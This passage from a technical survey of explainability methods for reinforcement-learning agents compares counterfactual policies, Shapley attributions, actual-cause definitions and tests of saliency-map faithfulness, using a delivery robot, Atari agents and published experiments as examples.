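| o4-mini | 3.59 | 4.23 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 | 4.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.50 |

Correctness rose for every model, but the comparison is biased towards AXIS. For each question, AXIS was scored on the round whose explanation had the best combined score for correctness and preference, while the model alone had only one attempt. Picking the best of several attempts raises the average even if the experiments don't improve the explanations.

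That selection did not use the judge's predictions, so they are better evidence, but they are mixed. Without an explanation, the judge predicted the goal correctly 56 per cent of the time and the next action 53 per cent. With AXIS, goal accuracy was higher than this for four of the five models, but next-action accuracy was clearly higher only for GPT-4.1 and Llama. The standard errors are about 0.1.

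AXIS did badly when another driver behaved irrationally or a building hid a vehicle. The models seemed to treat every driver as sensible, so they never proposed an experiment in which someone drove irrationally. The simulator runs only the experiments that the models propose, so it never ran the decisive one. Stronger models may propose better experiments, but the simulator would also have to predict how the other drivers react. Replaying a language-model agent raises further problems, because its tools and web pages may have changed since the run.

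### The nearest policy that behaves differently

Changing the actions in one run does not explain a habit. In 2023, Deshmukh and others introduced COUNTERPOL, which changes the policy itself. Given a policy π₀ and a target return R, it looks for the policy π that minimises

| J(π) − R | + k · D(π₀ ‖ π)

J(π) is the expected return of π. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how far the new action probabilities are from the old ones, and k now sets how heavily that difference is penalized.

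Suppose a half-trained robot takes the direct route half of the time when a person is in the corridor. In that state the direct route has a return of 4 and the detour 5, so the robot's expected return is 4.5. Somebody asks what change in its policy would raise this to 4.9. With k at 0.1, the counterfactual policy goes direct 10 per cent of the time, which reaches the target exactly. With k at 1, departures from the original policy are penalised more heavily, and the best compromise goes direct 29 per cent of the time, with an expected return of only 4.71. The "smallest change" therefore depends on the value chosen for k.

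Comparing the two policies state by state shows where different behaviour would have raised the return. COUNTERPOL reaches distant target returns in stages, measuring divergence at each stage from the policy reached in the previous one. If the target is the highest possible return, COUNTERPOL's objective becomes that of TRPO, a standard algorithm for training agents.

Return is often the wrong target, because an unwelcome habit may hardly affect it. Rachum and colleagues propose replacing J(π) with a *behaviour measure* m(π), the number that expresses a named pattern, and R with the desired level m*:

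| m(π) − m* | + k · D(π₀ ‖ π)

In the music recommender example, m could be the average probability of playing *The Final Countdown* over a fixed set of queries, and m* could be close to zero. A measure can also be a difference, such as the probability of overtaking minus the probability of staying in lane. Evaluating m requires no simulated runs because it depends only on the policy's action probabilities for a fixed set of observations, whereas COUNTERPOL needs many runs to estimate the return.

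They describe two similar substitutions. One would use Shapley values to show how much each feature contributes to m, and the other would trace m to the training records that raised or lowered it. The second could help explain where a habit came from, while a counterfactual policy shows only how the agent would act without the habit.

None of the three substitutions has been tested. Rachum and colleagues built a fast version of a motorway simulator in which developers can define such measures, and defined one for collisions. They picked six situations in which the agent had turned or accelerated and crashed two steps later, and averaged the agent's probabilities of taking those fatal actions. They tracked this average during one training run. The agent first learned to survive by driving slowly in the right-hand lane, and later sped up and crashed more often. They explain the change by the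 extra speed gaining more reward than the crashes lost, which they could see from the rewards without any of the adapted methods.

The measure can be misleading. If it counts overtaking only as a left turn 20 metres behind another car, an agent that prefers to turn at 10 metres will seem not to overtake. A minimal change of policy has the same problem, because it could lower the collision measure by correcting the agent's behaviour in the six chosen situations while leaving it just as reckless in another.

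## Where attributions and counterfactuals give different answers

An attribution and a counterfactual can both be correct about a decision and still leave a person with different beliefs about it. The delivery robot is a useful example because we know its rule. It takes the detour if the corridor door is closed or a person is in the corridor, and otherwise it takes the direct route. Its battery level has no effect on the choice.

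### Two trips

On the blocked trip, the door is closed and a person is in the corridor, so the robot takes the detour. On the clear trip, the door is open and the corridor is empty, so it takes the direct route.

The simplest attribution changes one reading at a time and scores it 1 if the decision changes and 0 if it doesn't. On the blocked trip, the door and the person both score 0, because either obstacle is enough for a detour. The smallest counterfactual must change both readings. If the door had been open and the corridor empty, the robot would have taken the direct route. On the clear trip, both readings score 1, and there are two smallest counterfactuals, one with the door closed and one with a person in the corridor.

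Shapley values average a reading's contribution over all the orders of revealing the readings, so calculating them requires a value for each reading still hidden. Suppose the hidden readings are the opposite of the actual ones. On the blocked trip, each obstacle then scores 1/2, as in the earlier example, because whichever is revealed first gets all the credit. On the clear trip, the calculation starts with a closed door and a person present. Revealing that the door is open changes nothing while the person is still there, so whichever reading is revealed last gets all the credit, and each again scores 1/2.

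Now suppose the hidden readings are unknown, and each obstacle is independently present half of the time. Before any reading is revealed, the probability of a detour is 3/4. On the blocked trip, revealing the first obstacle raises it to 1 and revealing the second adds nothing, so each scores the average of 1/4 and 0, or 1/8. On the clear trip, revealing the two readings raises the probability of going direct from 1/4 to 1/2 and then to 1, so each scores the average of 1/4 and 1/2, or 3/8.

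| Score of the door reading and of the person reading | Blocked trip | Clear trip |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the reading alone | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value, opposite state as baseline | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Shapley value, average over equally likely states | 1/8 | 3/8 |

The battery scores 0 in every case.

The scores of 0 make the robot look as if it ignored both obstacles. The scores of 1/2 avoid this mistake, but they are the same for both trips, even though a caretaker would have to clear two obstacles to reverse the first decision and add only one to reverse the second. The scores of 1/8 and 3/8 differ mainly because detours are more common than direct trips in this calculation, so there is less to explain about a detour. If each obstacle were present on only one trip in ten, the scores would be 0.405 on the blocked trip and 0.095 on the clear one, even though the robot's rule would be the same.

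A counterfactual with only one change doesn't show which other changes would also have altered the decision. Someone told only that the robot would have taken the detour if the door had been closed doesn't learn that a person in the corridor would have had the same effect.

### Necessity and sufficiency

A reading is *necessary* for a decision if changing it alone would change the decision. It is *sufficient* if keeping it guarantees the decision whatever the other readings are. The closed door is sufficient but not necessary on the blocked trip, and the open door is necessary but not sufficient on the clear trip.

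Few features of a real model are strictly one or the other, so Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, use degrees. Their degree of sufficiency is

β = Pr(y = y* | xⱼ ← a)

β is the probability of the actual output y* when feature j is fixed at its actual value a and the other features vary. If each obstacle is present half of the time, β is 1 for the closed door on the blocked trip and 1/2 for the open door on the clear trip. But it is 3/4 for the battery on the blocked trip, because the robot takes the detour in three quarters of cases anyway. β is informative only after one subtracts the base rate of the actual output, which is 3/4 on the blocked trip and 1/4 on the clear trip. This leaves 1/4 for the door on either trip and 0 for the battery.

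Mothilal and colleagues argue that counterfactual methods focus on necessity and attribution methods on sufficiency. The robot's Shapley values combine the two. The gain from revealing a reading first is 1/4 on both trips, which is how far the reading's sufficiency exceeds the base rate. The gain from revealing it last reflects its necessity, and is 0 on the blocked trip and 1/2 on the clear one. Averaging the two gains gives 1/8 for the blocked trip and 3/8 for the clear one, but the average doesn't show how much each gain contributed.

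Giving people only the necessary features would not solve the problem, since no single reading is necessary on the blocked trip. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) finds a similar trade-off among types of counterfactual explanation. Explanations that give necessary reasons are concise but may not exist, while explanations that give sufficient reasons always exist, but there can be a great many of them.

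### Actual causes and responsibility

Most people would say that the closed door had something to do with the detour on the blocked trip, even though the robot would have taken it anyway. Philosophers call this *overdetermination*: an outcome has two or more causes, each of them enough to produce it. Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, give a definition of cause that covers such cases. An event is an *actual cause* of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

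1. The event and the outcome both happened.
2. There is some setting of other variables, called a *contingency*, under which changing the event would change the outcome. The contingency must not alter the outcome by itself while the event stays as it was, even if one resets the variables that link the event to the outcome to their actual values.
3. The event includes nothing superfluous. Dropping a match can cause a fire, but dropping a match and sneezing cannot.

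The closed door is an actual cause of the detour under the contingency that the corridor is empty, because the robot then takes the detour if the door is closed and goes direct if it is open. The person in the corridor is also an actual cause, by the same argument with the door open. The battery is not, because it doesn't affect the route under any setting of the door and the corridor.

The second half of condition 2 handles *preemption*, where one cause acts before another can. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock hits first. Suzy's throw, not Billy's, caused the bottle to shatter, but it was not necessary because Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle a moment later.

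The same thing can happen inside a policy. Suppose the robot's program checks the door first and looks for a person only if the door is open. It makes the same decisions as before, but on the blocked trip it never detects the person. In a causal model with a variable for detection, the door is the only cause. The person would matter if the door were open, but only by being detected. If the door is open and detection is set back to "none", its value on the actual trip, the robot goes down the corridor. A method that uses only inputs and outputs can't find this difference, so it will treat the door and the person alike in both versions of the program.

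Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, turn actual causes into scores. If one must change at least k other variables before the outcome depends on a cause, the cause has a *degree of responsibility* of

1 / (k + 1)

Anything that is not a cause has a responsibility of 0. In an election won by 6 votes to 5, each vote for the winner has a responsibility of 1. If the result is 11 to 0, five other voters would have to switch before one vote could decide the election, so each vote has a responsibility of 1/6. For the robot, the door and the person each have a responsibility of 1/2 on the blocked trip and 1 on the clear trip. These scores differ between the trips and don't depend on how common the obstacles are, but they don't add up to a fixed total. In the close election, the responsibilities of the six winning votes add up to 6, whereas their Shapley values would be 1/6 each, adding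 up to 1, if the baseline were a unanimous vote for the loser.

Responsibility ignores how ordinary the alternative is. Bertossi, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Causality-based Explanation of Classification Outcomes*, imagine that a bank refuses a loan to Alice but once approved one for a customer who differed from her only in being born in Luxembourg. "If you had been born in Luxembourg" is a correct counterfactual and a poor explanation. They instead redraw a feature at random from the population and take the average change in the output, a measure they call COUNTER:

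COUNTER(i) = f(x) − E[f(x with feature i redrawn)]

Here f(x) is 1 for the outcome to be explained and 0 otherwise. If COUNTER is zero, the RESP score uses the smallest set of other features whose change leaves the outcome the same but makes feature i matter. It recalculates COUNTER with those features changed, then divides by one plus the size of the set. If each obstacle is present half of the time, RESP gives each obstacle reading 1/4 on the blocked trip and 1/2 on the clear trip.

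Papers also differ on what the actual causes are. Woydt, Kersting and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps*, use a later version of the definition, which allows other variables to be held only at their actual values. Under this version, neither obstacle is a cause of the detour by itself, and the two together form one joint cause. *Mathematical Explanations* (2024) reports the same result for a forest fire that either lightning or a dropped match alone would have started.

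Woydt and colleagues object that counterfactual explanations test only for necessity and so miss both overdetermination and preemption. The objection is right about preemption, but it applies to overdetermination only when the search cannot change several features at once. On the blocked trip, the smallest counterfactual changes exactly the two readings that make up the joint cause.

They also present an algorithm, prove that it finds every actual cause in a given causal model, and show that it is practical for models of up to 15 variables. A model of the delivery robot would easily stay within that limit, but a neural network has far more internal variables, and someone would first have to choose which ones to include.

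### How far the two kinds of explanation agree

Mothilal and colleagues compared two attribution methods with two counterfactual ones to find out how often real explanations diverge. The attribution methods were SHAP and LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the output near one input and uses its coefficients as scores. The counterfactual methods were Wachter's and DiCE, which generates several counterfactuals at once and favors ones that differ from one another. The researchers used all four methods to explain classifiers' predictions of incomes or loan outcomes for 200 cases from each of three datasets.

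They measured a feature's necessity by letting the counterfactual search change only that feature and counting how often the search succeeded. To measure sufficiency, they held the feature fixed, let the search change everything else, and recorded how much the success rate fell. By these measures, in the robot example, the closed door has a necessity of 0 and a sufficiency of 1 on the blocked trip, and the open door has a necessity of 1 and a sufficiency of 0 on the clear trip.

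The features that LIME and SHAP ranked highest often had low necessity and low sufficiency. In a German credit dataset with 20 features, each of the top three had a necessity below 50 per cent, and often below 30 per cent, while changing the features outside the top three changed the model's prediction almost every time. Sufficiency was close to zero in two of the three datasets.

Attributions are unlikely to score well on these tests, because each feature is compared with seventeen others, and holding a feature fixed earns no credit if the search finds any other way to change the output. Necessity still mostly fell from the first-ranked feature to the third, so the rankings carried some information about it.

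Mothilal and colleagues also converted counterfactuals into attributions by scoring each feature by how often it changed across a set of counterfactuals. On the German data, the correlation between DiCE's scores and those from LIME and SHAP was below 0.25 and sometimes negative. The methods agreed well on a dataset where one feature, a loan grade, dominated the prediction.

Methods of the same kind can also disagree with each other. DiCE rewards variety, so it tends to change features that a single closest counterfactual would leave alone. On the German data, its scores agreed less with those from Wachter's method than Wachter's did with those from LIME and SHAP. On hospital admissions data with 222 features, LIME and SHAP had almost no correlation with each other. An analyst would have concluded from DiCE that measures of severity taken on arrival mattered most, from LIME that the patient's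 complaint did, and from SHAP that demographic features did.

None of these models was an agent, so the figures don't show how often the methods would disagree about a trained policy. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) comes somewhat closer because it studies decisions that language models might make as part of an agent's work. In one task, a model chose a financial advisor for a client described by 18 features. The researchers measured necessity by replacing one feature with a very different value, and sufficiency by replacing the other 17 with "unknown". In the other task, a model rated the risk of a prompt, and the researchers removed risky passages instead of replacing features.

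They then ranked the three features that each model had named as most important, once by necessity and once by sufficiency. Across eight models, the correlation between the two rankings ranged from 0.18 to 0.35 for the advisors and from 0.38 to 0.87 for the prompts. These correlations are coarse because each ranking has only three features, but they suggest that necessity and sufficiency can rank features differently outside constructed examples, and that the size of the difference depends heavily on the task.

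### Combining the two

One way to combine the methods is to compute Shapley values against counterfactuals. Albini, Long and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations*, point out that SHAP always contrasts an input with some background set of other inputs, usually the training data. A rejected loan applicant then learns how she differs from the average customer, who may be nothing like her. Their method, CF-SHAP, uses a set of counterfactuals x′ for her own application x instead:

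v(C) = E[f(x_C, x′_rest)]

The features in C keep her values, the rest take theirs from x′, and E averages over the counterfactuals. CF-SHAP also reports whether each feature is higher or lower on average in the counterfactuals, because a Shapley value alone doesn't show which way to change a feature. Albini and colleagues also devised a measure of how well an explanation guides a person towards a different outcome, and CF-SHAP scored better on it than other attributions on three public datasets.

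For the robot, CF-SHAP gives the door and the person 1/2 each on both trips. On the blocked trip, the only smallest counterfactual changes both features. On the clear trip, there are two. The one with the door closed gives the door a score of 1, the one with a person present gives the person a score of 1, and averaging them again yields 1/2 each. If the search finds only the first, the door scores 1 and the person 0. The hybrid's scores therefore still don't show whether one change is enough, and they can be skewed by counterfactuals the search misses.

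Feature attribution could be more useful when a counterfactual changes too many features. In the bike-sharing simulation, even the method that changed the fewest changed about 12 of the 38. Shapley values computed against such a counterfactual would divide the change in the decision among those 12 features and give 0 to any that the policy ignores. The values would still depend on how the policy responds to mixtures of the original and counterfactual states, some of which may be impossible.

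Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning*, combine the methods differently. Shi and Liu published a version of the work in 2025 as *Counterfactual Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning*. Their counterfactual is another action, not another state. To explain why an agent prefers its best action a* to an alternative a, they use the difference in action value:

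v(C) = Q_C(s, a*) − Q_C(s, a)

Q_C is the action value learned by an agent that observes only the features in C. Another version averages the difference over all actions.

To apply this to the blocked trip, one can average the robot's known action values instead of training new agents, again with each obstacle present half of the time. With both obstacles known, the detour is worth 5 and the direct route 3, a difference of 2. The difference is also 2 if one knows only that the door is closed, and it averages 1.5 if one knows only that a person is there. Setting v to 0 when nothing is known, as Shi and colleagues do, gives the door 1.25 and the person 0.75. Unlike the earlier scores, these are in points of return and show that the closed door is the stronger reason, since it delays a robot on the direct route by seven minutes and a person delays it by six.

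The scores explain why one action is worth more than another, which is not always why the agent chose it. In the first grid that Shi and colleagues tested, moving right is the best action in every square outside the goal, so neither coordinate affects what a well-trained agent does. An attribution of its behaviour should give both coordinates 0, but their method gives most of the credit to the coordinate that changes when the agent moves right. This credit reflects what the move achieves rather than what the choice depends on, although Shi and colleagues take it as a sign that the method works. Training a new agent for each set of features adds another problem, which Beechey and colleagues raised. The new agents may behave quite differently from the one being explained.

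*Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions* (Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim, 2025) uses the name "counterfactual Shapley values" for yet another quantity. It calculates the effect of changing a group of variables within a structural causal model, so that a change to one variable carries over to the others it influences. If the robot's readings are independent, this gives the same 1/8 and 3/8 as before. The scores differ when the readings are dependent. In the quieter building, where the battery is low only on evenings when the door is locked, the battery scores 0 because changing it cannot affect the route. This calculation requires the causal model, or enough knowledge of it to calculate upper and lower bounds.

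### Whether attribution is already counterfactual

Attribution methods also measure how the output changes when an input changes, and the simplest ones are counterfactual methods with a different presentation. Blurring the ball in a Pong frame or taking a knight off the chessboard is an intervention on one part of the actual state, and the score is the size of the effect.

This is only partly true of Shapley values, because most of the comparisons they average don't start from the actual state. Bertossi and colleagues prove that with n features, the comparisons that change one feature and keep the others fixed contribute COUNTER/n to the Shapley value. With the battery left out, the open door's score of 3/8 on the clear trip includes 1/4 from these comparisons, and its score of 1/8 on the blocked trip includes nothing from them. With the bike-sharing system's 38 readings, these comparisons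 would have a weight of 1/38, and the rest of the score would come from states in which several readings differ from the actual ones.

The claim fails for Shapley values that use conditional averaging, which fills in hidden readings only from states that match the known ones. In the quieter building, this method gave the battery a score of 0.375, although no change to the battery would have altered the robot's route. Such a score describes what an observer can infer from a low battery rather than the effect of any intervention on the robot.

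Even when every comparison is an intervention, averaging the comparisons loses information that a counterfactual keeps. With the opposite state as the baseline, the door and the person each score 1/2 if a caretaker must change both to alter the route. They get the same scores if changing either one is enough, so she can't tell from the scores whether she needs to change both.

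## Testing whether an explanation is true of the agent

An attribution and a counterfactual can disagree about a decision even when both are correct, so disagreement alone doesn't show that either is false. Unlike the delivery robot, a trained network has no readable rule to check an explanation against, so researchers change the network, its input or its environment and see whether the result fits the explanation.

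### Scrambling the network

An explanation of what an agent has learned should change if one destroys what it has learned. In 2018, Adebayo and others turned this idea into a test for image classifiers, the *parameter-randomisation check*, which many papers call a sanity check:

1. Compute the saliency map of the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the output layer with random numbers and compute the map again.
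3. Do the same to the layer before it, and so on, until nothing remains of the training.
4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original.

If the maps stay similar, they depend more on the image than on the network. A method that mostly traces the edges of objects will outline the ball and paddles in Pong whether or not the network has learned to play. People are unlikely to notice the problem by looking at the maps, because they expect the ball and paddles to matter.

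*Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* applies the check to five methods that alter the input and rerun the agent: occlusion (covering a patch), the blur method of Greydanus and colleagues, SARFA, RISE and LIME. The agents had learned to play Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout with DQN, a standard value-based algorithm, and the researchers tested 1,000 states from each game. Most of the methods passed because their maps changed a lot as the layers were scrambled.

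The blur method's maps changed rather little when the output layer was scrambled, which is a poor result because that layer has the most direct influence on the choice of action. To find out why, the researchers altered the method in two ways. Using black circles instead of blurred ones made almost no difference. Counting only the change in the chosen action, instead of the changes in all the actions together, made the maps depend far more on the output layer. This measurement supports Puri and colleagues, who had already criticised the blur score on principle for mixing all the actions.

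LIME failed on one of the three similarity measures, the one that compares outlines. LIME divides a frame into patches and gives every pixel in a patch the same score, so the patch borders show up in every map of that frame. The outlines therefore match even if the scores inside them are completely different. The failure is probably due to a flaw in the measure rather than in LIME.

Passing the check is weak evidence that an explanation is true, because the check can detect a method that ignores the network but not one that misdescribes it. The taxi scores that Beechey and colleagues accidentally swapped would have passed, because they still came from the trained agent and would have changed if somebody had scrambled it.

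### Deleting and inserting inputs

The *deletion test* measures how well an explanation's scores rank the parts of the observation. An experimenter removes the parts one after another, starting with the highest-scored, and records how fast the agent's preference for its original action falls. A faster fall indicates a better ranking. On the robot's clear trip, with the door open and the corridor empty, replacing the door reading with its opposite reverses the decision at once. If an explanation ranked the battery first, the reversal would take at least one more step.

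The Atari benchmark uses the reverse of deletion, an *insertion test*, on the grounds that deletion is too similar to the way these five methods compute their scores. The test starts with a completely hidden frame and uncovers 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2 per cent of the frame, starting with the highest scores. After each step, it records the agent's output for the action the agent originally chose. A good ranking makes this output rise early, which gives a large area under the curve.

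The action value of a move in Pac-Man can be high because the move is good, or because the game is going well and any move would do. The researchers therefore ran the test with each of two outputs, the action value and the *advantage*, which is how much more the chosen action is worth than the state in general. They also hid the pixels in two ways, with black and with random noise. The table gives the average areas for Pac-Man, where a higher number is better. LIME has a range because the researchers tried three ways of dividing the frame.

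| Output and hiding method | Occlusion | Blur | SARFA | RISE | LIME | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action value, black | 3.08 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 1.01 | 2.47 to 2.83 | 0.53 |
| Advantage, black | 1.23 | 0.15 | 1.70 | 0.21 | 0.64 to 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Action value, noise | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 1.10 | 0.46 to 0.67 | 0.85 |
| Advantage, noise | −0.52 | −0.03 | −0.74 | −0.01 | −0.44 to −0.36 | −0.22 |

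One of the two factors that decided which method did best was whether the test concerned the value of the state or the merit of the action. With black pixels, occlusion was best for the action value and SARFA for the advantage. None of the SARFA maps the researchers examined marked the on-screen score, but maps from the other methods regularly did. The score is a good indicator of how well the game is going but is little help in choosing the next move, so both kinds of map may be right about different things.

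The results also depended on whether the method and the test hid pixels in the same way. Occlusion and SARFA had both computed their maps by hiding pixels with black, and they did worse than a random ranking when the test used noise. The researchers then recomputed the maps with grey patches for occlusion and noise for SARFA. In the test with noise, occlusion reached 2.98 for the action value and SARFA reached 1.12 for the advantage, well above everything in the last two rows of the table. In the test with black, both fell to about the level of a random ranking.

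This is a serious problem for anyone using the test to choose a method, because a high area may mean only that the method and the test define a missing pixel the same way. RISE came closest to working under all the conditions, but it did much worse than occlusion or SARFA did when their settings suited the test. Breakout was an exception, with LIME ahead on most measures. In Frostbite and Space Invaders, a random ranking beat every method on the advantage when the test used noise, at least until the researchers changed the settings.

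The comparison also shows the methods at their best, because the researchers tuned them on the insertion test, trying 4,918 combinations of settings on a small set of states. Many developers instead pick settings because the maps look reasonable, and they may not do as well.

### Retraining without the deleted inputs

Deletion and insertion both show the agent frames that could never occur in a game. If the agent's preference for an action drops sharply when half the screen is blacked out, it may have lost information it needed, or it may be responding erratically to a strange image. Some of the Atari agents assigned strongly negative values to a completely hidden frame, although nothing in such a frame indicates that the game is going badly.

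Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a test for image classifiers called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). They deleted the pixels that an attribution method scored highest from every training and test image, trained a new network on what was left, and measured its accuracy. Because the new network was trained on such images, any loss of accuracy comes from the missing information rather than from the images being unfamiliar. Several popular attribution methods were no better than choosing pixels at random.

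But the retrained network's accuracy shows whether the remaining pixels are enough to do the task, and the original network may have relied on other pixels. In the quieter building, the door is locked exactly when the battery is low. A new robot trained without the door reading will learn to take the detour when the battery is low, so it will make exactly the same trips as the original. Under ROAR, the door reading would appear unimportant, although the original robot relied on nothing else.

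Retraining raises a further difficulty for agents because they collect their own training data by acting, whereas a classifier's training images stay the same. An agent that can't see part of the screen will make different moves, reach different states and perhaps settle on another strategy. To know which pixels to delete in each new state, researchers would have to compute the old agent's scores there, even for states the old agent would never have reached. If the new agent earns less reward, the deleted pixels may have been essential, but the agent may also have explored badly or had an unlucky training run. Beechey and colleagues raised much the same objection to training new agents to calculate Shapley values.

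One could keep the data fixed by recording the old agent's games and training a new network only to predict the recorded actions from the remaining pixels. This prevents exploration from changing the data, but it doesn't solve the problem of the quieter building, where a low battery predicts the robot's actions just as well as a locked door does.

### Forty-six claims about game-playing agents

All these tests concern pixels, but people usually use saliency maps to learn about an agent's strategy, such as whether it aims at its targets. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined how researchers had supported such conclusions in 90 papers that cited work on saliency maps for agents. They found 46 claims, from 11 of the papers, that used the maps as evidence.

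All 46 claims were based on reading the highlighted regions as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 also included an explanation of the agent's behaviour. Only three were supported by additional experiments. In one case, saliency maps had suggested that a Pac-Man agent was memorising positions, so the experimenters placed an extra pellet beside its usual path, and the agent went past without eating it. In another, they turned the enemy formation in Space Invaders upside down, and the agent kept shooting from the left and failed to clear it. In the third, further games of Seaquest, where a submarine has to surface for air, confirmed that the agent mostly died of suffocation and not from enemies.

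The other 43 claims include all eight from Greydanus and colleagues, such as the conclusion that their Pong agent had learned a fixed routine. Some claims would be hard to test. One paper reported that its Seaquest agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and Atrey and colleagues ask what observation could prove that wrong. They recommend stating three things separately: which objects are salient, what the agent has supposedly learned about them, and what behaviour results. In Breakout, for example, the claim would be that the bricks are salient, that the agent has learned to recognise a partly finished tunnel in them, and that it therefore moves its paddle to send the ball there.

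To test claims in this form, they intervened on the game rather than the picture. They used ToyBox, a version of several Atari games that lets an experimenter set the position of every object and then draws the screen as usual. They distinguish these interventions from *distortions*, such as blurring, which alter the pixels but not the game. They also warn against "fat-hand" interventions, which change more than the experimenter intended, as when an engineer unlocks the corridor door to test the robot and thereby lets people in.

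The experiments used agents that had learned Breakout and Amidar with A2C, which trains a policy and a value estimate together. Each experiment was repeated with gradient, blur and object saliency.

In Breakout, a player bounces a ball off a paddle to hit a wall of bricks, and can score quickly by opening a tunnel and getting the ball behind the wall. A saliency map of one frame showed strong saliency at the tunnel, which fitted the popular belief that these agents learn to aim at tunnels. Atrey and colleagues reasoned that if this were true, the saliency should follow the tunnel when it moved. They shifted the bricks sideways, and the saliency weakened when the tunnel moved left and strengthened when it moved right. The pattern also changed when they mirrored the bricks, whether or not they mirrored the ball and paddle too. The saliency therefore depended on the tunnel's position on the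 screen and not just on the tunnel itself.

Amidar is a game like Pac-Man in which the player has to cover every passage while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as salient as the player. One explanation was that the agent used the score to guide its route, which could work because the game is deterministic and the same score tends to come up at the same point. Atrey and colleagues changed the display in four ways and ran each version 50 times for 1,000 steps. They then correlated the change in reward with the change in the score's saliency. The results for object saliency were as follows.

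| Displayed score | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Random number every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 | 7.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Fixed for the whole game | 0.041 | 0.20 |
| Counting down from 3,000 | 0.119 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ |

Every change altered the total reward, usually because the agent died early, but the saliency of the score followed almost the same course as in the original game. The main text says that all but one of the correlations between changes in saliency and changes in reward are insignificant, but according to the p-values in the appendix, all but one are significant. The p-values also seem to be calculated as if the 1,000 steps were independent, though successive moments of a game are not. The size of the correlations matters more, and even the largest, 0.274, means that changes in saliency account for only about 7.5 per cent of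 the variation in the changes in reward.

This experiment supports saliency maps more than Atrey and colleagues suggest. The maps marked the score as important, and changing the score did affect how the agent played. But the maps could not show how the agent used the score, or which changes to it would harm the agent's play most.

Atrey and colleagues tested whether an agent had learned to watch for nearby enemies, as its saliency maps seemed to suggest. In 1,000 frames of ordinary play, object saliency showed no consistent relation to an enemy's distance from the player. With the blur method, closer enemies tended to be more salient, with modest correlations between −0.19 and −0.32 for all five enemies. The researchers then changed the enemies' positions. With object saliency, the correlations lay between −0.06 and 0.04. With the blur method, only one enemy still had a statistically significant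 correlation, of −0.13. Most of the relation seen in ordinary play must have come from something else, such as where on the board the encounters took place.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are a tool for exploring, not explaining. Researchers can use the maps to form hypotheses, which they must then test by experiment. The evidence supports this, though it comes from only two games and one kind of agent, and it counts more against people's interpretations of the maps than against the maps themselves. The argument about the tunnel assumes that an agent that recognises tunnels will treat them alike wherever they are, as a person would. A trained agent may have no such general concept. If it always digs on the same side, it has hardly seen a tunnel on the other. A map that changes when the tunnel moves may then accurately describe an agent that responds to something narrower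 than "a tunnel".

The tunnel and enemy experiments also measured only saliency, not whether the agent sent the ball towards the moved tunnel or avoided the moved enemies. An agent could do both even if the saliency did not match the predictions, so these two results undermine the evidence for the claims but do not show that the claims are false.

### Connecting saliency to behaviour

Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, fill part of this gap. They add up the saliency of all the pixels belonging to each object, such as the ball or the bricks, and average the totals over a fixed set of frames. This gives a profile of how an agent's saliency, which they call attention, is divided among the objects, and they track that profile through training. Because the frames stay the same, any change in the profile must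 come from the network's weights. Tracking the profile serves some of the same purpose as the randomisation check, since a method that only traced edges would give the same profile throughout training.

Their main method, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts from the network's output and passes it back layer by layer, dividing it among the neurons that contributed to it. They repeated the main results for Breakout and Pong with gradient and perturbation methods.

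In Breakout, the experimenters compared ten agents from each of four training algorithms. Agents trained with DQN and a variant of it, QR-DQN, placed about 60 per cent of their attention on the bricks, compared with about 20 per cent for A2C and PPO. QR-DQN, A2C and PPO reached similar scores, so performance alone would not have revealed the difference. When the experimenters recoloured the bricks, DQN and QR-DQN agents lost almost all their reward, while A2C and PPO agents played as well as before. Recolouring the displayed score and the wall, which received little attention, did not affect any of the agents.

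The maps led to a prediction about behaviour that could have been wrong, and 43 of the 46 earlier claims lacked this kind of evidence. But the share of attention on an object doesn't show which of its properties the agent uses, or how much reward depends on it. A2C and PPO gave a fifth of their attention to the bricks, yet performed no worse when the colour changed.

A second experiment used two versions of Pong with two balls. Hitting the second ball earned nothing in one version and a reward in the other. The researchers tested 20 trained agents from each version in 100 trials where the agent could reach either ball but not both. The agents mostly went for the ball they had given more attention. Swapping the balls' colours made no difference, so the agents weren't choosing by colour. Agents from the first version still sometimes played the worthless ball, as expected given that they continued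 to attend to it.

The third experiment is less convincing. A simulated arm had to press whichever of four buttons matched a colour on a display, and the agents relied more on their sense of the arm's position than on vision. Since the buttons never moved, Beylier and colleagues suspected that the agents had memorised where they were. New agents, trained with buttons that shifted by 10 centimetres, paid more attention to the buttons. But these agents had barely learned the task, with an average score of −4.5 compared with 76.4 for the original agents, so the two groups differed in skill as well as in whether they needed to see where the buttons were. Testing the original agents with moved buttons would have shown more directly whether they had memorised the positions.

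The approach requires a list of objects in advance, so it can't reveal that an agent relies on something missing from the list. Most of its results also concern groups of agents and averages over many frames. They support the claim that DQN agents depend on the look of the bricks, but not a particular reading of one heat map.

### Surrogates and the agreement score

A *surrogate* is a simpler model, such as a decision tree, that somebody trains to imitate a policy so that people can read it in place of the network. The usual test of a surrogate π̂ is how often it chooses the same action as the agent:

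agreement = (number of states where π̂(s) = π(s)) / (number of states tested)

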